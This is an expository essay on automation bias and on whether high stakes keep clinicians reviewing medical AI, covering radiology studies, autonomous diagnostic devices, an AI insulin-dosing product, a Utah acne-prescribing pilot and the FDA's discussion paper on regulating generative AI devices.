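Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the grades. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

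| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even when the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the wrong grade about a fifth of the time. Someone who copied every suggestion would have graded 70% of the 40 test mammograms correctly. By the percentages in the table, the inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%.

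These figures exaggerate the danger in ordinary practice. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of them wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. A wrong grade also isn't always a missed cancer. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the study didn't measure how well the same radiologists would have done without one.

Experience seems to protect people from some errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it.

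For autonomous software, the more worrying error is a false all-clear. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of this error. Other reports on automation, including Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, tend to discuss bias in general.

Ten readers from the NHS breast-screening program read 60 exams with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the software missed fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many software errors, but radiologists in PRAIM also found fewer cancers in scans tagged "normal" when they could see the tag.

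### 227 radiologists and a better algorithm

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines why a good second opinion may not help. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. They saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an algorithm's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference standard.

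The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers calculated that an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's judgment would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. But on average, seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate, and they took about 4% longer.

Clinicians who saw the algorithm's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to them. This helped when the algorithm predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when its predictions were uncertain. The two effects roughly canceled out.

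Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how a radiologist updates an opinion:

log odds after the prediction = b × strength of the algorithm's evidence + d × log odds before it

The strength of the evidence is also a logarithm. Someone who weighed everything perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the algorithm far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the algorithm's new evidence should multiply the odds by 10. The chance should rise to 71%, but with these weights it rises only to about 35%.

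The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although the algorithm had analyzed the same X-ray. For example, a score of 40% may be high for an average patient but low for one with a suspicious shadow. A radiologist who has already seen the shadow should become less worried, but one who takes the score at face value becomes more worried. In 22.5% of the assessments, a radiologist who took the score at face value would have become more worried when they should have become less worried, or the reverse, and in those cases the predictions made accuracy worse.

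About 48% of the radiologists improved with the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues report that Martin (2026) found in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that those who judged their own accuracy well gained more.

The algorithm was a research model that gave probabilities, whereas the autonomous eye devices give a fixed result such as "refer", so the exact weights may not apply to them. But a doctor who reviews a device's result would see the same image as the software, and so would face the same problem of counting evidence twice.

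### What happens in real hospitals?

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an FDA-authorized product to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year.

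The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking it less carefully. We can't tell which from agreement rates alone. Patient mortality didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, although a modest rise in missed clots might not show up in mortality. Some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive results while others accepted nearly all of them, so how much review protects a patient depends heavily on who does it.

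In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study of 54,991 women, radiologists discussed mammograms that either a colleague or the software had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by the software alone, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. The recalls therefore found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist alone and 10 per 1,000 flagged by the software alone.

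The radiologists were right to be selective, since most of the software's flags were probably false alarms, but they may have dismissed too many. The researchers planned to count the cancers that later appeared in women whose flags were dismissed, which would show how much disease the radiologists had missed in their discussion.

### Better than the doctor, worse than the software

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It reports the differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

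| Comparison | Effect of combining them (g) |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, when AI was better | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one set of experiments. In sorting pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

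Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Like MASAI, the trial is good evidence that software helps doctors, but neither trial tested whether doctors using the software do better than the software alone.

The 106 experiments all appeared before July 2023 and included students and online workers as well as doctors, so the averages can't predict what would happen with a particular medical device. Many of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyzed the same studies and found tentative signs that human–AI combinations did better when people learned whether their answers were right. Radiologists who review normal scans rarely get such feedback quickly,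 because a missed cancer can take years to appear.

### Doctors working with language models

Large language models, which can discuss a case in ordinary text, present a different problem. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now several generations old, but better models won't much help doctors who can't tell when to accept the advice.

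Training may not be enough to solve this. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. More generally, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) calls the evidence that these models improve doctors' accuracy in realistic settings "limited and mixed".

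Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference. The doctors apparently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but this doesn't show that they were catching its mistakes.

None of these trials tested software that examines an image and gives a fixed result, so their scores don't carry over to the autonomous devices. But Sánchez's suggestion that doctors benefit more from AI when its output is easy to check might apply to them. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot on a mammogram, but checking an all-clear means searching the whole image again, which takes about as much work as reading it without the software.

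### Should software and clinicians divide the cases?

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the study of 227 radiologists, and Eric Topol, who had criticized the claims made for IDx-DR's trial, argued in a 2025 editorial for giving software and radiologists separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three arrangements:

- The software goes first, for example by gathering the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
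- The radiologist goes first, and the software then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- The software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

The last arrangement includes the autonomous reporting of normal scans. Rajpurkar and Topol argue that combining the work of clinicians and AI can lead to "automation neglect and automation bias", according to Radiology Business. They don't recommend full automation either, and they want hospitals to pilot each arrangement first.

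Agarwal and colleagues calculated how to divide chest X-rays between radiologists and an algorithm when checking for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the algorithm's costs nothing. If missing an opacity cost less than $100, the algorithm should decide almost every case alone. Even if a miss were extremely expensive, radiologists should take part in only about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the algorithm's prediction. When the algorithm rated an opacity very unlikely, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction.

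This is the best argument against mandatory review, but it comes from a calculation. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their combined result was slightly positive but too uncertain to show a benefit. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew the software had already removed the easy cases.

The right threshold for flagging cases can also change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms. The software found 54% of the cancers detected over 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. But when the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, its threshold needed recalibration. A screening program that relied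 on the old threshold could have sent the wrong cases to its radiologists.

### Reasons to keep a clinician

Software can report only what its developers designed it to find, whereas a specialist may notice something unexpected. This is a strong argument for specialist review, but not for review by a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph.

Clinicians also know things that aren't in the image. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on a chest X-ray, which is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough and more likely to be cancer if not. In their experiment, seeing the clinical history brought radiologists' estimates a modest 4% closer to the reference standard, while seeing the algorithm's predictions brought no significant improvement.

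A named clinician also gives patients someone to hold responsible. Dratsch told RSNA that people show less automation bias when they feel accountable for their decisions. Money may not have the same effect, since Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy and saw no significant difference. A lawsuit is a much bigger threat than missing a bonus, and may be becoming more likely. Sánchez cites an opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. But a doctor who is responsible for a result may still lack the time or skill to check it.

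Patients may also trust a result more if a clinician has approved it, which could prevent some of the repeat GP visits that NICE's public members expected. But that extra trust would be unjustified if the clinician barely looked at the image.

The last concern is that doctors will lose skills they no longer practice. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced detection software and some after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The study covered only the three months before and after the software arrived, so a change in patients or the season could explain part of the drop, and nobody knows whether the drop lasted.

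Mandatory review could also cause the skill loss that people often cite as a reason to keep doctors involved. The Polish doctors used the software as an assistant and made every decision themselves. If the software did weaken their skills, review could do the same to radiologists who get used to software marking their scans. Autonomous reporting could cause a different loss of skill, because radiologists would see far fewer normal scans, but no one appears to have measured that.

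Skill loss would matter most when the software failed. Vara's monitoring system responds to a warning by sending every scan back to radiologists, so its safety depends on how well they can still read without help. A screening program could protect that ability by having its radiologists regularly read some scans, including normal ones, without seeing the software's result. It could also check how many cancers they find.

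## Do higher stakes keep a human in the loop?

High stakes do not always keep a human in the loop, even in medicine, where a missed tumor can kill. Software already clears patients of blinding eye disease in the United States and of skin cancer in England without a clinician's review, and in Europe it may now do the same for breast cancer. These cases contradict the common expectation that the more harm a wrong decision could do, the more likely a person is to check it before it takes effect. Milder versions of that claim hold up better, such as the idea that high stakes make regulators ask for more evidence or make hospitals slower to buy.

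### Who makes the claim?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a careful version of the view that higher stakes keep a human in the loop. They argue that AI spreads slowly through tasks where errors have serious consequences. Developers can't foresee every condition in which a complex model will have to work, so regulators such as the FDA limit how fast it is adopted. Organizations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has done well with less critical ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this caution to come mostly from market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

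Their medical example is a tool from the health records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting what the doctor already knew.

Keeping a human in the loop can let weaker software into high-stakes work, because people expect the human to catch its errors. The sepsis tool, for example, sent alerts to doctors, who still made the decisions, and hospitals used it for a condition that can kill within hours. IDx-DR, which works without a clinician's review, first had to pass a trial in 10 ordinary clinics.

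Narayanan and Kapoor call having a person review every case "extreme" and warn that the reviewer tends to approve the system's decisions without scrutiny, or that a less safe competitor wins. They expect people to keep control instead through audits, monitoring and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Vara's monitoring system, which can send a site's mammograms back to radiologists, is a circuit breaker. Autonomous diagnosis is therefore compatible with their essay, but not with the stronger claim, which people often make, that high stakes will keep a person reviewing every case.

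Their argument about markets fits diagnosis less well. They write that safety is profitable in transport because people can usually trace a crash to the product, whereas harm from social media is much harder to attribute. A missed diagnosis is more like the harm from social media. Nobody rereads an image the software has marked as clear, and the FDA's database had only one adverse event report for autonomous eye devices after eight years. A company whose software misses more disease than a rival's might lose few customers over it.

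### Buyers, regulators and lawsuits

High stakes could keep a human in the loop because buyers want one, because regulators require one, or because the threat of lawsuits forces companies and hospitals to have one. The evidence for each of these reasons is different.

In *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, lawyers at the firm McGuireWoods expect clinical AI to remain a support tool "rather than make independent diagnostic or treatment decisions", citing human-in-the-loop requirements and state laws on who may practice medicine. They wrote this after a June 2026 announcement, when American eye software had been making a screening diagnosis independently for eight years. The FDA's special controls for that software don't require a clinician to look at the image, and neither does the EU's AI Act.

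Regulators and health agencies ask for a human in particular cases. Vara's certificate requires a radiologist to read every mammogram the software doesn't clear. NICE wants a clinician to review every patient with black or brown skin whom DERM assesses, because DERM's developers have data on too few cancers on darker skin to show how well it works there. The severity of the harm can't explain NICE's rule, since a missed melanoma is just as dangerous on pale skin.

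The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep a doctor involved. In the Alabama case over a heart-screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its license left final decisions to doctors. Digital Diagnostics, however, accepted liability for its software's results. Vaidya reported that provider groups want the FDA to hold makers of generative AI devices responsible for how the devices perform. If the law shifted liability to makers more generally, some of the legal incentive to insist on review would move from clinics to makers.

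The claim about buyers has the most support. Few American clinics use the eye software, and most of the hospitals known to have ChestLink have kept a radiologist involved. Both facts have other possible explanations, but "stakes" needs a clearer definition first.

### What makes the stakes high?

A wrong all-clear is worse when the harm is severe, fast or permanent, or when no later test would catch the mistake. It also matters what would have happened to the patient without the software. The ratings in the first five rows of this table are rough judgments, and the last row comes from the main study of each product.

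| | IDx-DR (eye screening) | ChestLink (chest X-rays) | DERM (suspected skin cancer) | Vara (screening mammograms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm from a miss | Blindness | Death | Death | Death |
| How fast it can happen | Months to years | Days to years, depending on the disease | Months to years | Months to years |
| Can later treatment undo it? | Rarely | Often for an infection, rarely for cancer that has spread | Rarely, once melanoma has spread | Rarely, once the cancer has spread |
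| Next scheduled check | Another test in 12 months | None | None; the patient watches the lesion | Next screening invitation |
| Without the software | Often no exam | A radiologist's report | A dermatologist's opinion, often late | Two radiologists |
| Share of disease it would clear by mistake | 13% | 0.9% of abnormal X-rays | 2.3% of skin cancers | 1.6% of cancers found |

All four products can miss something that ruins or ends a life, yet all are allowed to work without review. Severity alone therefore doesn't separate them from the assistive products, which require a clinician's review.

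How fast a disease progresses explains which AI works without clinician review better than the stakes do. Retinopathy, melanoma and breast cancer usually take months or years to cause their worst harm, which leaves some time to catch a missed case. The machine that closed cervical smear cases without human review in 1998 also looked for a slow disease, in women who came back for repeat tests. ChestLink is the exception, since a chest X-ray can show a problem that needs treatment the same day. Hospitals have also been most cautious with ChestLink.

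But the need for speed can also be a reason to remove the human. An automated external defibrillator, the device on the wall in many airports, analyzes a collapsed person's heart rhythm and determines whether a shock is needed, with no clinician present. People accept this even though a life is at stake, because the person would usually die before a doctor arrived.

The defibrillator is an extreme case of the fifth row, in which the alternative to the software is nothing. That row also helps explain the last one. IDx-DR misses about 13% of the disease it looks for, and the FDA accepted this partly because so many of the patients would otherwise go unexamined. The three products that replace a specialist's opinion miss about 1 to 2%. IDx-DR's trial used a tougher reference standard, which explains part of the gap. Even so, a mammography program that missed 13% of cancers could not replace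 two radiologists.

A specialist reviews every positive result from the four products before treatment starts, while nobody checks an all-clear. This could support the claim that higher stakes keep a human in the loop, since humans remain wherever a result would lead to something drastic. But a false all-clear for melanoma can do far more harm than an unnecessary biopsy, so the lack of review for all-clears counts against the claim.

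How much work checking takes explains this better than the stakes do. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, specialists examine the 168 whom the software refers, which takes relatively little work and removes many errors. To find the 13 patients it missed, they would also have to examine the other 832, which is most of the work that the clinic bought the software to avoid.

### Is it the task rather than the stakes?

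A rival explanation is that software works alone where the task is narrow, its accuracy is easy to measure and specialists are scarce, regardless of the stakes.

Software that answers one question can replace a clinician only when the clinician was reading the image to answer that one question. This is the case in diabetic eye screening and screening mammography, and mostly the case for a photograph of a single suspicious mole. The software that looks for blood clots in the lungs has about as narrow a task as IDx-DR, yet radiologists still read every scan. They also have to look for pneumonia, tumors and everything else the scan might show, so removing them from the search for clots would save little.

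Chest X-rays are again the exception. ChestLink checks for 75 abnormalities, and Leiden's hospital found that it couldn't take enough of the patient's clinical context into account. Its use without a radiologist is most plausible in Kaunas, where it handles routine checkups and the task is closer to checking whether anything is wrong with a healthy person.

Accuracy is also easier to measure for some products. For mammograms and moles, biopsies and later diagnoses show whether the patient had cancer. Reading centers have graded retinal images on a fixed scale for decades. For chest X-rays, the reference is usually the opinion of other radiologists.

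A shortage of specialists fits as an explanation for the eye devices, the World Health Organization's advice on tuberculosis, and British dermatology, where queues are long. It fits Vara less well, because the German sites in its main study had enough radiologists to read every mammogram twice. It also leaves out professional resistance. American radiologists have publicly opposed software that reports normal scans on its own. Eye software in primary care mostly reached people who weren't seeing an eye doctor, so it threatened fewer doctors' incomes.

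Task breadth and an uncertain reference standard explain hospitals' caution somewhat better than severity does, but these products aren't enough to decide between the two explanations. ChestLink has the broadest task and the least certain reference standard, but it also deals with the diseases that can do harm fastest, so either explanation would predict caution. To separate them, we need a narrow task with fast, serious harm and a broader one with mild harm. Insulin dosing is close to the first, and acne treatment is close to the second.

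### UpDoc: insulin doses within a doctor's limits

Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours. On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, software that tells patients how much insulin to take. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* limits it to adults with type 2 diabetes.

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reconstructs how the device works from FDA records and patents. The doctor first enters a treatment plan with dosing instructions, glucose targets and safety rules. The patient then reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. A conversational program probably turns these answers into structured data, and a separate program calculates the next dose by fixed rules, within the doctor's plan. The device is meant to escalate cases that fall outside the plan.

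A clinician therefore makes the decisions in advance and handles exceptions later. These descriptions don't suggest that anyone approves each dose. McGuireWoods writes that patients enter their data and receive new instructions from the software.

UpDoc's 510(k) contained no clinical testing, according to Innolitics. The company compared its product with d-Nav, an earlier program that also calculates insulin doses. The FDA regulates UpDoc under a rule written for lung-function calculators, which lacks the detailed special controls that apply to eye devices. The agency therefore asked for less clinical evidence for UpDoc, which could harm a patient the same day, than for eye devices, whose mistakes usually take years to cause harm.

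This makes sense if regulators respond to how much the software decides and how easily they can check it, but is hard to explain if they respond mainly to stakes. An engineer can test a dosing rule by working through the arithmetic, but can test a program that reads retinal images only by running it on such images. The doctor's limits also cap the harm from a wrong dose, provided the doctor set them well.

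The conversation is the harder part to check. Innolitics suggests that the main risk is that the language model extracts the wrong facts. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 150 and the program records 250, the fixed rules will work correctly but still give the wrong dose. The FDA also approved a plan for future changes. Updates that follow it don't need a new 510(k), but they must keep the fixed dosing rules.

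People disagree about whether UpDoc counts as generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other content. The company says UpDoc uses large language models with patients, and in June 2026 announced it as the first cleared product of its kind. MedTech Dive later reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both statements could be defensible, because the public FDA record doesn't mention a language model and the regulated function is the dose calculation. Innolitics also cautions that the June announcement might refer to a newer version than the one cleared in December.

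### Utah: acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which AI writes a patient's first prescription for acne. The company behind it is Nolla Health (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), the patient scans their face with a phone app that costs $4.99 a month and answers questions about their medical history. The AI then scores the acne's severity and recommends one of eight approved drugs.

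The pilot lasts a year and covers only mild to moderate acne. All eight drugs go on the skin. The company's chief executive says their side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness. Doctors withdraw in stages:

| Stage | What a doctor does | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 prescriptions | Reviews each one | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 patients | Reviews each prescription | Weekly, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
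| The rest of the year | Reviews at least 10% | Monthly, after the fact |

If doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That is enough assurance for a cream that might irritate the skin, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000, because the pilot could easily reach its last stage before any reviewer saw a death.

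Insulin carries higher stakes than acne cream but appears to get less review. At the start of the Utah pilot, a doctor approves each acne prescription from Nolla's AI, while UpDoc's patients appear to get each insulin dose directly from the software. Nolla's AI has to diagnose the patient's skin condition and choose the drug, and it has no record yet. UpDoc's software adjusts a drug that a doctor has already chosen.

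The stakes still seem to have determined what Utah was willing to try. The state picked a mild condition and drugs that are hard to misuse. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), its other two new pilots cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. These also sound like cautious choices. A refill, for example, usually continues a decision a doctor has already made.

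McGuireWoods expects doctors to stay in charge partly because state rules on the practice of medicine can block autonomous AI. The pilot also weakens that reason, because a state can make exceptions to those rules.

### The FDA's grid

The FDA has begun to consider how stakes should affect the rules for generative AI. On August 18, 2026, it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that places each function of a device on a grid according to how independently the function acts and how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output. The FDA stresses that the paper isn't guidance and doesn't propose any policy change.

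The first axis starts with information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a heart risk score. Next comes information that pushes someone toward an action, then action under a clinician's supervision, and finally fully autonomous action. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the agency's examples:

| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
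|---|---|---|
| Gives information that directs action | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts fully on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

A maker can't move its product to a lower-risk part of the grid by adding "talk to your doctor" to the output. Software that patients use directly may count as riskier, because patients can't check the answer. The FDA also treats excessive caution as a failure, since sending everyone to the emergency room does harm.

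The grid includes a category for software that acts alone when a mistake could be severe. The FDA doesn't rule such software out, and the paper suggests that riskier functions would need more evidence. A human reviewer would then be one way to lower a product's risk, and a company could choose to provide stronger evidence instead.

It is unclear how much evidence the FDA would require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't say how much scrutiny each part of the grid would get, or how the grid relates to device Classes I, II and III. The law firm adds that formal policy could be years away. Key guidance took years to arrive after a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices in general.

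The grid also leaves out what care the patient would otherwise get. Software for people with no doctor would fall in the same cell as software that replaces a good specialist if both did the same thing. The FDA could still weigh that difference as a benefit when it reviews a particular product, as it did with IDx-DR.

### Testing software like a doctor

An eye device gives one of a few fixed results, so a trial can count how often it is right. A program that holds an open-ended conversation can face more situations than any trial could cover. The FDA notes that nobody tests doctors on every case they might meet either. It is considering evaluating software in a similar way to doctors, with exams first, then tests in more realistic settings, then regular checks once the product is in use.

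The exam would cover up to ten areas, depending on the product. According to Innolitics, they include recognizing an emergency, staying within the intended use, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses, and working equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy. Makers would have to test the finished product, since configuring its language model may change how the model behaves.

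The agency lists five ways to confirm the results, in order of increasing rigor:

- running the software on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care with its outputs hidden
- having actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases
- carrying out a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial

Not every product would need a prospective study. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights adds that, depending on the device's intended use, the comparison could be between a clinician using the device and the device alone. This comparison would directly test whether a reviewer helps. Most existing trials of medical AI don't test this, because they compare doctors with and without the software.

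Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to doubt the exam half of the FDA's idea. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but they say this reveals little about whether it can practice law, because exams overemphasize knowledge and underemphasize skills that are hard to test. Exams also test for the mistakes that people tend to make. A doctor who can calculate a child's dose will usually notice that the patient is a child, but we can't assume that software will. IDx-DR's sensitivity fell from 97% in the laboratory to 87% in ordinary clinics, and its task was far simpler than a conversation. The realistic tests are therefore the more important half of the FDA's idea.

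The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a trial measures one version of a product at one moment, while monitoring can find failures that no trial would predict. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers, who would save money under this approach, but its argument is good for errors that show up quickly. If an insulin program starts recommending the wrong doses, the error will show in patients' blood sugar within days.

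Replacing review before sale with monitoring afterward is a much worse trade for software that gives all-clears. An average German screening site would need at least three years to detect a doubling of missed cancers. The FDA seemed to recognize a similar problem when it denied the 2025 petition to replace some radiology 510(k) reviews with monitoring after sale.

### What the comments objected to

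The FDA had received more than 500 comments by early November, and RAPS says their advice varied widely. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, likes the idea of the grid but objects that it gives no "consistent basis for placing a device on either axis". IDx-DR shows the problem, although it isn't generative AI. Its message to refer a patient could count as information that directs a family doctor to act, which is the description a company would prefer, but it could also count as autonomous because the doctor can't judge whether it is right.

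The Chamber also worries that sharp lines between categories could lead companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. Innolitics already advises companies that want to avoid a De Novo request to put fixed clinical rules behind the conversation, as UpDoc does. Regulators can therefore keep doctors involved without requiring it, by making a product easier to clear when a doctor has set its limits.

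The Chamber also doesn't want the FDA to treat software as riskier just because patients use it. It would rather the FDA consider what happens between the output and the treatment, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. This is reasonable, and it applies to clinicians too. A family doctor is no better than most patients at checking a retinal photograph, so the user's job title matters less than whether the user can recognize a mistake.

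The Chamber also rejects the term "competency", because it suggests that software has general abilities like a person's. It wants the FDA to encourage evaluations of how a product performs each of its intended tasks, which would also identify where the product fails. The two approaches may not differ much in practice, since the exam topics would depend on each product's use. But a label that lists tasks and failures would help a clinic more than one that calls the software competent.

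Digital Health Insights asks how the "average clinician" standard would fit with liability law, which neither approach answers. A patient harmed by software that matches the median doctor might be told that the software met the standard of care. Half of all doctors would have done worse, but a hospital can stop using a bad doctor, while the software may be repeating its mistake in hundreds of hospitals.

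### Easy cases and reluctant buyers

One could defend the claim that higher stakes keep a human in the loop by arguing that the autonomous products are exceptions. By June 2026 the FDA had authorized 1,614 AI devices, fewer than ten of them for autonomous eye screening. Companies picked diseases that develop slowly and patients who mostly turn out to be healthy. Nobody publishes a list of the autonomous products that companies considered and dropped, or that regulators discouraged before companies applied.

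This is a fair objection to the view that autonomy will soon spread through medicine, but it doesn't show that high stakes are what has held autonomy back. If they were, autonomy should be much more common among low-stakes devices than among high-stakes ones, and no one appears to have made that comparison. Clinicians also check plenty of low-risk software, such as programs that only measure an organ.

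Low use of the autonomous eye test could be a sign that clinics want a person to look at the photographs. Remote reading by humans grew quickly while use of the autonomous test stayed flat, as we would expect if that were true. But the price of the software and the difficulty of getting good enough photographs could also explain the low use.

Slow adoption is weak evidence that high stakes hold back autonomous diagnosis, because new technology spreads slowly almost everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Most of that work presumably carried lower stakes than medical diagnosis. To attribute slow adoption to the stakes, we would need to know that clinics adopt autonomous diagnosis more slowly than assistive software with similar costs.

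Hospitals' choices after buying a product are more informative, because price and equipment no longer explain the difference. Chelsea and Westminster stopped checking DERM's benign results, though a missed melanoma can be fatal. Most of the known ChestLink hospitals kept a radiologist as reviewer. DERM could discharge about 36% of Chelsea and Westminster's patients on its own, whereas ChestLink could clear only about 8 to 12% of hospital X-rays. Whether hospitals keep a reviewer seems to depend on how much they would gain by dropping one. The evidence is weak because there are so few hospitals, but severity alone wouldn't produce this pattern.

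Vara's certificate is good evidence against the claim that regulators require review, but it is almost no evidence about what hospitals want, because screening programs are free to ignore it.

The clinic or hospital that chooses the software saves the money, while the patient risks losing sight or dying if it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that companies in many industries neglected safety when others would bear the consequences and customers couldn't judge the product. Patients can't judge diagnostic software either, and the members of the public on NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face examination. NHS England wants hospitals to get patients' consent before DERM analyzes their images. The share who refuse would directly measure how patients weigh the stakes, but no hospital appears to have published it.
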